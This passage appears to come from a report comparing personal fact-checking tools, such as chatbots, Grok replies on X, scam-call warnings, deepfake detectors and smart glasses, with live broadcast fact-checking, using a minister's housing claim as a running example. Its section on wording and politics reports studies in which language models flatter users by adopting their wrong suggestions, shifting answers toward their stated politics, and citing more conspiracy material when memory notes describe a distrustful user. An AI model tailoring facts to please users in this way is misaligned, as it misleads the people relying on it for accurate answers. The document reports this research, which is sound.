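Some personal verification tools check a statement that a person has come across, such as the minister's claim about housing. These include chatbots, fact-checkers' messaging bots and browser extensions. Other tools check what the person is seeing or hearing at that moment. For example, deepfake detectors estimate whether software made a picture, video or voice, and some phones warn their owners that a caller is probably a scammer. Smart glasses could do both, because they have microphones and usually a camera.

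| Tool | What triggers it | Where it runs | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | The person asks a question | The company's servers, usually with a web search | A written answer, often with links |
| Messaging bot | The person forwards a message | The fact-checker's servers | A published fact-check, if one matches |
| Browser extension | The person asks for a check of the page they are reading | The browser and a language model | A verdict and sources |
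| Deepfake detector | The person uploads a file, or software scans sound or video as it plays | Usually a company's servers, sometimes the device | A score for how likely the file is to be fake |
| Scam-call warning | A call from an unknown number | The phone | A sound, a vibration and a warning on the screen |
| Smart glasses | A spoken question | The glasses, a paired phone and a company's servers | A spoken answer or text on the lens |

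### Asking a chatbot

A chatbot with web search searches, reads the results and writes an answer, which is roughly what the second half of a live system does. About 10% of Americans get news from chatbots at least sometimes, according to Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*. About half of those users have seen information they believed was inaccurate, and a third struggled to tell what was true.

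Current chatbots handle many false claims well. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test that the American broadcaster ran with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. They took 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025, and asked six popular chatbots two questions about each. On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. To count as a debunk, an answer had to begin with a correct reply, analyse the claim soundly and reach the right conclusion. When researchers asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had shelled, all six chatbots said the premise was wrong.

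Some of the failed answers were partly right. One false story held that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. Meta AI wrongly attributed it to the French magazine *Le Point*, but it came from a video that impersonated the magazine. Meta AI did add that it could find no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph, which many readers would never reach.

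NPR also compared chatbots with ordinary search engines. A search passed if at least one relevant link on the first page did not repeat the falsehood. Chatbots failed less often than search engines, even though this standard was generous to search. The AI summaries that appear above search results failed more often than the links did, although Google's debunked most of the stories and Microsoft Bing's debunked fewer than half. Google objected that such questions are rare. The test had only 30 questions, so small differences between products may be due to chance.

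Mike Caulfield, whose overnight agent checked photographs on X, told NPR that a chatbot usually gives a better answer when asked to look at the evidence again. Asking again takes seconds, so someone with a private question has little reason to skip it.

The results of Full Fact's chatbot trial look much worse than those of NPR's, partly because 32 of the 39 major errors Full Fact listed concerned a picture or a video. Google objected that Full Fact had used out-of-date Gemini models through a developer channel, and said that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims when Google retested them. But by then the chatbots could find Full Fact's published articles, so the retest doesn't show what a user would have read on the first day. OpenAI's objection is stronger. Full Fact had given the models links to social media posts instead of the image files, and a model that can't open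 a picture has to guess from the text around it.

Outdated answers are another weakness. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, Full Fact staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and assessed the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. Many answers were reliable, and none repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. But some chatbots presented old policies or figures as current, and some applied the rules of one part of the United Kingdom to all of it. A chatbot could make the same mistake with a question about the minister's housing figures, because statistics for England leave out Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

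An answer can include links and still not match its sources. NPR cites research from Washington University in St. Louis that found the cited pages did not support about one in nine claims in Google's AI summaries. A small fraction of the unsupported claims were invented, and the rest lacked citations. Anyone who plans to repeat the minister's figure still needs to open the page and check that the figure is there.

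### Messaging bots and browser extensions

Some fact-checking organisations, such as Maldita.es in Spain, run a bot on WhatsApp. Someone who receives a suspicious message forwards it to the bot, which compares it with the organisation's published checks and sends back any match. This is claim matching, so the bot can't answer a question about a new claim. It suits private messaging, though, because the same rumour reaches thousands of people and fact-checkers can't read their chats. Journalists can also see from the forwarded messages which rumours are spreading.

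Chatbots also benefit from curated evidence of this kind. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports a test of 15 language models on about 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had already checked. A curated database of evidence helped the models more than open web search did, which suggests that a large archive could help a messaging bot.

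A browser extension lets a person check a claim without copying it into another program. Gavi's *AI shows promise in the fight against fake news* describes one, developed by the researcher Dorsaf Sallami, that lets a language model search the web for current information. Without a search, the model can use only its training data, which may predate the claim.

### "@Grok is this true?"

On X, anyone can tag the chatbot Grok in a reply to a post and ask whether the post is true, and Grok answers in the same thread. This is a mixed case, because one person chooses the claim to check but anyone can read the answer. According to Indicator, "@grok is this true" was the most common message to the bot in the six months after X added it in March 2025.

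In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) studied these requests and similar ones to Perplexity, a rival chatbot that also answered on X. The latest version, from September 2026, covers 1,555,275 fact-checking requests in English between February and September 2025. Users who asked Grok were more likely to be Republicans, and those who asked Perplexity were more likely to be Democrats.

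The latest version also measures accuracy. Three professional fact-checkers rated 188 posts. Grok-3, the model at the time, agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other (59.3%). This doesn't mean Grok was right on 57.9% of posts. When experts disagree this often, agreement with them can't show whether a system is highly accurate or just plausible. Short posts often mix a true fact with a misleading implication, so two careful people can rate the same post differently.

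The two chatbots also disagreed with each other. In the February 2026 version of the study, they gave the same rating to 52.6% of the posts that both had checked. For 13.6%, one chatbot rated the post true and the other rated it false, so a user's choice of chatbot could reverse the answer.

Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, examined what people ask Grok to check. They collected a 10% random sample of requests from January and February 2026 that contained phrases such as "is this true", which gave them 47,899 queries. After removing deleted posts and replies, they had 29,294 questioned posts. Grok gave a clear verdict of true or false on 19,042 of them and judged 51.4% of those true.

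The finding that people doubt true posts about as often as false ones depends on Grok's verdicts being right. As a check, Wack and Warren had a Perplexity model judge 600 of the queries. Where it could reach a conclusion, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. Both chatbots could make the same mistakes, but the finding would change only if the errors were mostly in one direction.

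Other kinds of fact-checking rarely confirm that a claim is true. Across 39 professional organisations, only 8% of verdicts were "true", because journalists mostly choose claims they suspect are false. Wisconsin Watch, which answers readers' questions, is an exception, with 73.7% rated "true". X's rules prevent Community Notes that confirm a post from appearing under it, so none of the 2,981 that volunteers wrote on the questioned posts appeared.

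Grok also answers far more often than Community Notes does. Only 3.3% of the posts that users asked Grok about had a displayed note, and 84.4% had no note at all. Grok typically answered within a minute, while a displayed note typically appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok. But nobody reviews Grok's answers, whereas volunteers approve each note before X displays it. Readers often can't easily check the answers themselves, because only 30.4% named a source or gave a link, while 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches and 9.8% gave no support.

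Grok's answers are public, but most get few views. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) analysed 169,137 exchanges in many languages from the bot's first three months on X. In 17.8% of them, users asked Grok to verify something. The typical reply had 44 views and no likes, and 76.8% of users asked only once. A wrong answer therefore usually reaches a few dozen people. Occasionally a reply on a popular post reaches many more, and no editor is there to correct it.

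Grok may also be drawing people away from Community Notes. In a working paper reported by Indicator, Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou used the three months before Grok's arrival to project participation without it. In the next three months, requests for notes, contributors, notes and ratings all fell below the projection. Three months is a short basis for a trend, and other changes at X could explain the fall. Bobek and colleagues found that posts with more questions to Grok were no more or less likely to get a displayed note. Both findings could be true if Grok reduced activity across the whole site rather than on particular posts.

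### What the answers do to people's beliefs

*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment in which people saw political headlines with fact-checks from an older version of ChatGPT. The model recognised most of the false headlines but labelled only 15% of the true ones as true. The fact-checks didn't make people better overall at telling true headlines from false ones.

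Later experiments used better models or correct fact-checks and found clearer benefits. In *@Grok Is This True?*, 1,592 Americans saw fact-checks from Grok or Perplexity, and their beliefs became more accurate by about as much as in studies of professional fact-checks. In three experiments with 3,978 people, reported in Chae and Tewksbury's *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking* (2024), fact-checks still helped readers who knew that AI had written or found them.

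In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) provide the most detailed evidence on what happens when the chatbot is wrong. They ran two experiments with 705 Americans. Each person rated their trust in eight political headlines, half of them false, from 1 to 5. They then asked a chatbot about each headline and rated the headline again. The chatbot, built on GPT-5.1, had web search and opened each answer with "true", "false" or "unverifiable". The table shows the average change in trust.

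| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Correct | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | Wrong | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False | Correct | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | Wrong | +0.45 | +0.27 |

A wrong verdict on a true headline did about as much harm as a correct one did good. The effect on trust in true headlines therefore depends on how often the chatbot is right about them. If it is right on a share p of true headlines and calls the rest false, the average change in the first experiment would be

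0.93p − 0.96(1 − p)

A chatbot would raise trust in true headlines only if it got more than about 51% of them right. The chatbots in the experiment were right on 80–91%, so they helped. The older ChatGPT was right on 15%, and at that rate trust would fall by 0.68 points. If the model called the other 85% unverifiable instead of false, trust would still fall by about 0.40, because in the first experiment "unverifiable" lowered trust in true headlines by 0.63. In the second experiment it raised trust slightly, so the effect of an undecided answer is uncertain.

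Ordinary chatbots are probably less accurate than these, which He and colleagues instructed to cite a fact-checking site such as Snopes where possible. Fact-checkers had already covered all the false headlines, but they would not yet have covered the minister's new claim. Participants also rated each headline right after reading the answer, so the experiments don't show whether the change lasted.

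He and colleagues also tested whether people reject a chatbot from the other political side. One version could use only left-leaning news outlets and the other only right-leaning ones, and each was told to reflect that outlook. The chatbot's politics made little difference, and trust moved in the correct direction even when they were opposed to the user's. However, a chatbot that the user saw as politically distant was less convincing about true headlines that favoured the other side. When people could choose, 88.8% of liberals picked the left-leaning chatbot and 64.2% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one.

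Renault and colleagues found a stronger political effect for Grok. When participants knew that a fact-check came from Grok, Republicans and Democrats responded differently, but their responses to Perplexity didn't differ by party. This is probably because many Americans already associate Grok with Elon Musk, whereas the chatbots in He and colleagues' experiments were new to everyone. An unfamiliar or neutral AI may even have an advantage. USAPP's *AI fact checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement* (2025) reports that in an experiment with simulated social media posts, fact-checks worked on Republicans, especially when they came from AI.

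### Scam warnings during phone calls

A phone feature that warns the owner about a scam call is the closest personal equivalent of a system that fact-checks live broadcasts, because both must process speech and give a result before the event ends. Google announced such a feature, Scam Detection, for its Pixel phones in November 2024. It performs most of the same steps as LiveFC, but in a different way.

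The phone's owner has to turn the feature on. According to Google, it then works only on calls that could be scams and never on calls with saved contacts. The phone therefore doesn't have to process most of its owner's conversations, whereas a debate checker has to process the whole programme.

**Speech and speakers.** The phone analyses the sound of the call. Working out who is speaking (diarization) is much easier than in a debate, because the owner's voice comes from the phone's microphone and the caller's arrives over the network, so the two are already separate. This separation also makes overlapping speech much less of a problem.

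LiveFC selects individual claims to check, while Scam Detection looks for patterns in a conversation. Google's example is a caller who claims to be from the phone owner's bank and asks for an urgent transfer because of a security breach. That combination is suspicious even if no single sentence is worth checking.

The phone doesn't search for evidence. Google says that the audio and transcript never leave the phone and that the phone doesn't keep them after the call. This protects the owner's privacy, but it means the software can't check whether the bank really called.

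**Verdict.** On newer Pixels, Gemini Nano, a language model small enough to run on the phone, judges whether the call is likely to be a scam. It can do this without looking up evidence because it is judging the caller's behaviour. A real bank doesn't ask customers to move their savings to a "safe account", so the request is itself a strong reason for suspicion. The minister's housing figure offers no such clue, because true and false statistics sound alike.

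**Publication.** The phone plays a sound, vibrates and shows a warning. Nobody reviews it first. The owner decides whether to hang up.

Delay matters differently here than on television. The software has to warn the phone's owner before they send money, but many scam calls last several minutes, so it can wait for a few suspicious signs before interrupting. Warning the owner after the caller's first sentence would cause many false alarms.

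Most calls are genuine, so even a low rate of false alarms can make many of a phone's scam warnings wrong. Suppose someone receives 300 calls a year from unknown numbers, 6 of them scams, and the phone warns about 5 of the 6. If it also warns about 1% of the 294 genuine calls, it gives about 3 false alarms, and 5 of its 8 warnings are right. At 5%, it gives about 15 false alarms and only a quarter of its warnings are right, so the owner might start to ignore them.

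False alarms are more acceptable in a phone's scam warnings than in a broadcaster's fact-checks. Someone who hangs up on a real bank can call back on the number printed on their card and lose only a few minutes, while a missed scam could cost them their savings.

### Deepfake detectors

A deepfake is a picture, video or voice recording that software has generated or altered to look or sound real. A detector is usually a neural network trained on genuine and fake examples. It looks for traces of the software, such as unnatural textures or frequencies, and returns a score. Most detectors check files that people upload to a website. The phone maker Honor and the security company McAfee have released detectors that run on the device and scan a video call, or the sound of a clip, as it plays.

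Deepfake detectors perform much worse outside the laboratory, because fakes found online come from programs missing from the training data and lose quality as people compress, crop and repost them. Deepfake-Eval-2024, a benchmark published in 2025, measures this drop on videos, audio and images that circulated online in 2024. It uses AUC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen fake higher than a randomly chosen genuine file. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

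The AUC of leading open-source detectors fell by 50% on video, 48% on audio and 45% on images compared with older test collections, enough to take a nearly perfect detector close to guessing. Commercial detectors did better. The best was right on about 78% of videos, while the researchers estimated that human forensic analysts reach about 90%. Both generators and detectors have changed since 2024, so these figures are a better guide to the gap between laboratory and real-world results than to the accuracy of current products.

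A score from such a detector is hard for one person to use. Suppose a detector is right on 78% of both fake and genuine videos, and 1 in 10 of the videos someone checks is fake. Of 100 videos, it correctly flags about 8 of the 10 fakes and wrongly flags about 20 of the 90 genuine ones, so only about 8 of its 28 flags are right. A "not fake" result is more reliable, since it is right for about 70 of the other 72 videos, but 90 of the 100 videos were genuine to begin with.

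Even a perfect deepfake detector would leave many people misled, because a genuine video can have a false caption. At least ten of the errors in Full Fact's trial involved real footage from a different place or time than claimed. Grok misidentified a 2022 video of a fire in Saudi Arabia as Tel Aviv under Iranian attack, and one Gemini model misidentified a religious procession in Poland as a protest in Southampton. A deepfake detector would correctly classify both videos as genuine, and a viewer might take that as confirmation of the caption.

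Full Fact also lists the opposite mistake, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled genuine footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated. It did so again after Full Fact had published its check. Such false alarms let people dismiss real evidence.

### Smart glasses

Smart glasses are ordinary-looking glasses with microphones, speakers and, on most models, a camera. *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists 12 representative products released up to June 2026, including models from Meta, Xiaomi, Huawei and Snap. Half have a display in the lens, and the others rely on sound. Smart glasses can recognise objects, translate, summarise and give directions. A wearer can also ask the built-in assistant whether a claim is true, just as they would ask a chatbot, but without taking out a phone.

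The glasses' size limits what they can do unprompted. Most of the listed models with a published battery capacity have between 160 and 272 milliampere-hours, a small fraction of what a phone holds. The glasses therefore do light work themselves, such as listening for a wake word, and send harder questions to a company's servers. To fact-check continuously, they would have to stream every conversation to those servers or run a much larger model than they can handle now. Zhang, Chen and Liu (2026) warn in *From Seeing to Acting* that a list of features doesn't show what a device can do reliably, partly because feedback can arrive too late to be useful.

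Researchers have built prototypes that stay on, such as the one in *VisionClaw* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026). It runs on Meta's Ray-Ban glasses and sends sound and about one picture a second through a phone to Google's Gemini, or sound alone to save the battery. Four of its developers used it in daily life for a total of 25.8 hours and spoke to it 555 times, to look things up, shop or save notes. It is a general assistant that acts on request, so it doesn't interrupt a conversation to dispute a statistic. But it shows that today's hardware can supply the sound and pictures a fact-checker would need, at least for short periods.

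The Wearable Reasoner, which Danry and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab presented in *Wearable Reasoner* (2020), was an early attempt to help people judge what they hear. Bild, in *Trust Me, I'm an AI*, describes it as a pair of glasses that listens for arguments and tells the wearer whether they come with supporting evidence. In an experiment using arguments about divisive social issues, when the device explained its feedback, participants found arguments with evidence more reasonable than those without, and tended to agree with them more.

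The Wearable Reasoner didn't check whether the evidence was true. If the minister said "We built more homes than they ever did, because official figures show 200,000 last year", the device might classify the claim as supported because the sentence gives a reason, even though the historical table shows it is false. Such a device could even help a speaker who invents evidence.

A newer MIT Media Lab project, *Feeling-the-Facts* (2026), does aim to check facts. It explains that most fact-checking tools suit text, which people can pause on or copy, while a spoken claim is gone in seconds and searching on a phone mid-conversation is awkward. The proposed device would listen continuously, pick out claims, check them on the web and give the wearer a slight vibration with a short summary to glance at. These steps are nearly the same as LiveFC's, but the result goes to one person.

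*Feeling the Facts* (2026) reports a study in which 34 people tested a simulated version of this device. Participants became better at telling true claims from false ones as they heard them, and checked more claims than people without support. They also relied on the device too much when it was wrong. Because the device was simulated, the study doesn't show how often a real one would mishear a claim or find the wrong evidence. A real device would also have to work despite café noise, and its wearer would have a second or two to decide whether to believe the vibration.

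## How the two kinds of tool differ in practice

Live fact-checking tests whether a statement is true. It assumes the speaker made the statement, because the newsroom has the broadcast. Personal tools may also test whether a voice, picture or video is what it seems to be. A deepfake detector, for example, can correctly classify a video of a minister as genuine even though the housing figures in it are wrong.

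| | Live fact-checking with an editor | Chatbot | Scam-call warning or deepfake detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks what to check | Software, then editors | The user | The user, or software on the device |
| What the tool checks | The statement | Usually the statement | Whether the caller, voice or picture is real |
| Time allowed | A few minutes, while the debate is on | As long as the user will wait | Until the user acts, for example by sending money |
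| Who sees the result | Everyone who follows the broadcast or feed | The user | The user |
| Who reviews it first | An editor | Nobody | Nobody |
| How an error comes to light | The speaker, a rival party or a viewer complains | The user doubts the answer or opens the source | The user calls the bank back or finds the original video |
| How people get a correction | The newsroom publishes one | The user asks again | Usually they don't |
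| Who answers for it | The broadcaster | Unsettled, between the company and the user | Mostly the user, who decides what to do |

Community Notes and Grok's replies on X have features of both kinds of tool, because individual users draw attention to a post but anyone can read the result.

### One sentence, checked twice

Suppose the debate starts at 8 pm, and at 8.14 the minister says, "We built two hundred thousand homes last year, more than they ever did." A broadcaster's system with an editor might handle it like this:

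- **8.14.** Software transcribes the sentence and attaches the minister's name.
- **8.15.** The software has split the sentence into two claims and found the national statistics. It marks the total as supported and the comparison as disputed.
- **8.16.** An editor replays the audio to confirm the number and opens the historical table, which gives 210,000 for the previous government's best year.
- **8.18.** A colleague reads the draft and checks that both figures count the same kinds of home.
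- **8.19.** The broadcaster publishes: "200,000 is about right. 'More than they ever did' is wrong: their best year was 210,000."
- **8.24.** The minister's press officer calls to explain that the minister meant the yearly average. The editor adds this to the live blog but keeps the verdict, because the minister said "ever".
- **8.50.** The presenter puts the figure of 210,000 to the minister, who has to respond on air.

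A viewer at home asks a chatbot instead:

- **8.14.** The viewer hears the sentence and picks up a phone.
- **8.15.** The viewer types, "Did the government build more homes than the last one?" The figure, the year and the word "ever" have gone.
- **8.16.** The chatbot answers yes. Builders completed 198,000 homes last year, compared with an average of 180,000 a year under the previous government. It links to the official statistics.
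- **8.17.** The viewer puts the phone away, believing the minister.

The chatbot's answer contains no false statements, but it compares last year with an average, which is a reasonable reading of the typed question but not of the minister's claim. The editor had a recording, while the viewer had to reconstruct the sentence and select the claim from memory.

The chatbot had advantages, though. It answered three minutes before the broadcaster published anything, and it would probably have given the right answer by 8.17 if the viewer had asked about the previous government's best year. The viewer could also have asked about homes in a particular town, which no broadcaster would check during a national debate.

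### How wording and politics change a chatbot's answer

Rewording a question can change a language model's answer even when the meaning stays the same. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reworded factual and mathematical questions, checked that the meaning had not changed, and put them to 13 language models. The new wording turned right answers wrong or wrong answers right for up to 23% of the questions, but these changes mostly cancelled out, so average accuracy usually moved by no more than five points. The newest models tested, GPT-4.1 and Qwen 3, date from April 2025, so current models may do better.

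Leading questions cause a related problem. In *FramingQA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) varied how a question presented the same facts. In one example, a model agreed that someone's legal problem was a question about courts, but also agreed when asked, "This is not a courts question, correct?"

Users can make a model's answers even less accurate by including a wrong opinion in the question. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) tested 14 open models on 42,000 factual questions, with and without a suggested answer from the user. Every model was least accurate when the suggestion was wrong. The most harmful wording presented the opinion as shared: "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" It cut average accuracy by 29 points, to 28%. Attributing the wrong answer to an expert cut it by 16 points. Whether users claimed to be experts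 themselves made almost no difference. Larger models resisted wrong suggestions better.

Those models answered from memory, and chatbots with web search seem harder to mislead. Half of the 30 questions in NPR's test were worded as if a false story were true ("why did this happen?"), but the chatbots still debunked about three-quarters of the stories overall. The language of the question can also matter. NPR cites a study in *Nature* that found models gave more positive answers about China's government when researchers asked in Chinese than in English.

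Models also adjust to a user's politics. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, asked six models 500 survey questions that divide Americans by party. With no information about the user, 70–77% of the answers were closer to those of Democrats than of Republicans. When the question began "As a conservative Republican", the share fell to 14–43%. Describing the user as a progressive Democrat raised it to 85–93%, a smaller change, probably because the answers already leaned Democratic.

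A user's stated opinion and stated identity are separate influences on a model's answers. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models and found that some were swayed more by opinion and others by identity (*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*). A company that tests only for agreement with stated opinions could therefore miss a model that adjusts its answers to suit users who say they are Republican.

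Both studies used questions of opinion or policy, which have no correct answer. Answers to factual questions probably vary less. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) compared the answers ChatGPT gave to invented users with different politics, and found that answers to scientific questions varied less than the others. The news ChatGPT showed these users still differed.

Many chatbots store notes from earlier conversations, so they may have information about a user's politics even when the question doesn't mention them. In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) tested the effect of such notes by asking six OpenAI and Anthropic models, all current in October 2026, five questions about the US midterm elections. For each question, he gave every model the same ten search results and changed only a short stored note about the user.

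The note "The user identifies as a Republican" moved the first three cited sources to the right, by about as much as replacing one left-leaning source with a right-leaning one in every fifth answer. A matching note about a Democrat had no clear effect. When the note described a user who distrusted the mainstream media and was developing a theory about the integrity of the election, the share of answers that cited an article with misinformation or a conspiracy theory rose by 6.3 percentage points. This effect varied greatly by model, with the share rising from 24% to 54% for Claude Opus 5.5, while the three OpenAI models never cited such an article.

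Hagar counted citations rather than verdicts, and an answer can cite an article in order to reject it. A note that the user liked a particular publisher put that publisher among the first three sources in 33–39 more answers out of every 100. Some personalisation may help, because a sceptical viewer may accept the figure of 210,000 more readily from a familiar newspaper. It does harm when a preference also changes which facts the answer includes.

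### One verdict for everyone

A broadcaster's system starts from the speaker's words, so a viewer's phrasing and politics can't change the result. The software still has to interpret words like "last year" and "they", but it does this once for all viewers, and anyone who disagrees can dispute the published version.

But viewers can reject a shared verdict as partisan. In the experiment USAPP reported, 1,450 Republicans saw made-up social media posts that endorsed real statements by Donald Trump, most of them false. Labels from AI reliably changed how participants reacted to the false posts, but labels from independent fact-checkers did not. The effects were small, and across all types of label, the share of misleading posts that participants engaged with fell by 1.8 percentage points, from 57.5%.

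AI could lose this advantage if it gets a partisan reputation. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that short messages implying that ChatGPT was biased against the reader's party made the chatbot less persuasive, though it still changed some minds. Politicians who already attack fact-checkers could use the same tactic against chatbots. Newsrooms can't prevent such attacks, but they can publish their evidence so that critics have something specific to dispute.

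### The same errors in public and in private

If a system produces 100 verdicts during a debate and 10 are wrong, a million people who see all 100 on screen receive 10 million wrong verdicts between them.

If an editor passed only 30 verdicts, picked at random, about three would be wrong. A careful editor who drops doubtful items might let one wrong verdict through, so viewers would receive a million wrong verdicts in total instead of 10 million, but each viewer would miss 61 correct ones.

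Finally, suppose the broadcaster shows nothing and the million viewers each ask the same chatbot, which is also right 90% of the time.

| Arrangement | Correct verdicts received | Wrong verdicts received |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 on screen | 90 million | 10 million |
| Editor passes 30, of which 1 is wrong | 29 million | 1 million |
| Each viewer asks a chatbot about all 100 claims | 90 million | 10 million |
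| Each viewer asks a chatbot about one claim | 900,000 | 100,000 |

The third row is unrealistic, since nobody would type 100 questions during a debate, but it shows that private answers can contain as many errors as public ones. Those errors can also do similar harm. He and colleagues found that people's trust in a headline depended on a chatbot's verdict, even when the verdict was wrong.

If the chatbot got each claim wrong for a different tenth of viewers, those who compared answers would soon notice that they disagreed. If it were wrong about the same ten claims for everyone, comparing answers would only reassure viewers, because their answers would match.

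Errors tend to repeat. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, gave a small open model 300 real claims with a fixed set of evidence for each. It was right on 186, or 62%. They then had it check each claim five times, with the evidence in a different order each time, and took the most common verdict. If its errors had been independent, at least three of the five answers would have been right on about 215 claims, or 72%. The vote was right on only 196, so the model was making many of the same mistakes each time.

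Using another company's model to check the first helps less than people might expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice exam questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors. The rate may differ for open questions about a politician, but if it were the same, an editor who looked only for disagreements between two models would miss about 60% of the claims that both got wrong.

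Errors in public fact-checks are easier to find than errors in private answers. Suppose a broadcast has a million viewers, and one in 10,000 knows the housing statistics well enough to spot a wrong verdict. If the verdict appears on screen, 100 people can spot the error and complain to the same newsroom. If each viewer instead asks a chatbot about one of 100 claims, and the questions are spread evenly, 10,000 people ask about housing and about one of them spots the error. That person has seen only one bad answer in a private conversation. The company might find the pattern if it searched its records, but the other 9,999 people would probably never hear about it.

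### What a public correction adds

When a correction is public, the speaker learns of it and can respond. In the example, the press officer's call gave the editor an explanation to add, and the presenter's question gave the minister a chance to withdraw the comparison. If the same million viewers had learned the truth privately, the minister could have repeated the claim at the next debate without knowing that anyone doubted it. On X, as described above, a displayed note roughly doubled the odds that an author would delete a misleading post, whereas a private answer to a reader gives the author no such reason to delete it.

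A public correction also lets viewers know what other viewers know. Suppose 600,000 people ask a chatbot and learn that the previous government's best year was 210,000. Each knows the minister was wrong, but not how many others know it. When a colleague repeats the boast at work, one of them may let it pass to avoid an argument. After an on-screen correction, a viewer can mention something the colleague probably saw too, and an interviewer can open with it the next morning. A candidate who knows the audience has seen the correction also risks more by repeating the claim.

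A public correction works only if people see it. Grok's replies on X are public, but they create little shared knowledge because their typical audience is 44 people.

A public correction can spread a false claim to people who missed it, and a politician embarrassed in front of a million viewers may defend the claim harder. A committed supporter may find it easier to accept a correction from a chatbot, because they can change their mind without admitting it to anyone.

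### Who answers for a mistake

A broadcaster is responsible for the labels it shows, whether a journalist or software wrote them. In Britain, the broadcasting code of the regulator Ofcom requires broadcasters to report news with due accuracy and, normally, to correct significant mistakes on air quickly. A minister wrongly labelled as having invented a figure may also be able to sue for defamation. These risks give broadcasters a practical reason to employ an editor.

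Liability for a chatbot's private answers is less settled. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the American radio host Mark Walters sued over a false account of him embezzling money, which ChatGPT had produced for a journalist. In May 2025 a court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI, partly because the company warned users about errors and the journalist hadn't believed the account. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta that year over false statements from its chatbot, and they settled in August. In October he sued Google over similar statements.

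Private answers make defamation cases harder to bring, because the injured person first has to find out that the answer exists. A user who posts a false answer publicly also takes a legal risk, since repeating a defamatory statement can itself be defamation.

Kovalchuk (2026) explains in *Can the EU AI Act's Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?* that the EU's AI Act has required companies since 2 August 2026 to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system and to mark AI-generated content. Organisations also have to label certain kinds of deepfakes and AI-generated text on matters of public interest when they publish them. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), generative systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks, a grace period that has now ended. Content that was circulating before 2 August needs no mark, according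 to Cobalt, another law firm. A missing mark therefore doesn't show that a clip is genuine.

The most important part of the Act for live fact-checking may be an exemption that, according to the privacy-software company Usercentrics, covers AI-assisted content a person reviews before publication. To qualify, the Act also requires somebody to hold editorial responsibility for the text. A check that an editor approves would then need no AI label, while an explanation that software writes and puts straight on screen probably would. Broadcasters should be careful about relying on the exemption, because the law firm Ropes & Gray warns that the European Commission's guidelines can narrow exemptions that seem to apply from the Act's text alone. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Luxembourg industry federation FEDIL.

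These duties to the viewer concern disclosure rather than accuracy, so a chatbot that identifies itself as AI meets them even if it gets the housing figures wrong.

Recording raises a different legal problem. The candidates in a televised debate know that microphones are on, but people talking to someone in smart glasses may not. US federal law generally lets one participant record a conversation without telling the others. California requires everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation, and German criminal law forbids recording someone's private speech without permission. A wearer who travels could break the law by leaving on a recording setting that is legal at home.

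Having the device listen only on request doesn't fully solve this. To check what a friend has just said, the glasses must already have recorded it, even if they keep only the last few seconds. The wearer could instead repeat the claim aloud, which avoids recording the friend, but they may misremember the words, as a viewer can. It also matters where the audio goes. Google's Scam Detection keeps call audio on the phone, whereas the VisionClaw prototype sends audio, including the friend's voice, to a company's servers.

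### Which tool suits which task

For the main claims in a debate, the best choice is a newsroom's published check that shows its sources, if one exists. When people fully review every check, newsrooms cover perhaps one claim in twenty, so viewers will often have to look elsewhere.

A chatbot suits claims that nobody has checked and questions about a viewer's own town or job. The experiments on wording suggest that the viewer should copy the speaker's exact words from a transcript or clip, add the name and date, and ask "What evidence supports or contradicts this?" rather than "This is a lie, right?" If the chatbot stores notes about its users, a temporary conversation that doesn't use them should reduce their influence on the answer. For the minister's comparison, the viewer could open the linked table in a minute and see whether the answer used an average or the best year.

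A fact-checker's messaging bot is a good first step for a rumour in a private chat group, because journalists may already have checked it. A scam-call warning suits a threat that develops within minutes, but someone who receives a suspicious call without a warning should still hang up and call the bank's published number. A deepfake detector's score is weak evidence on its own, and finding out where a video first appeared is often more useful.

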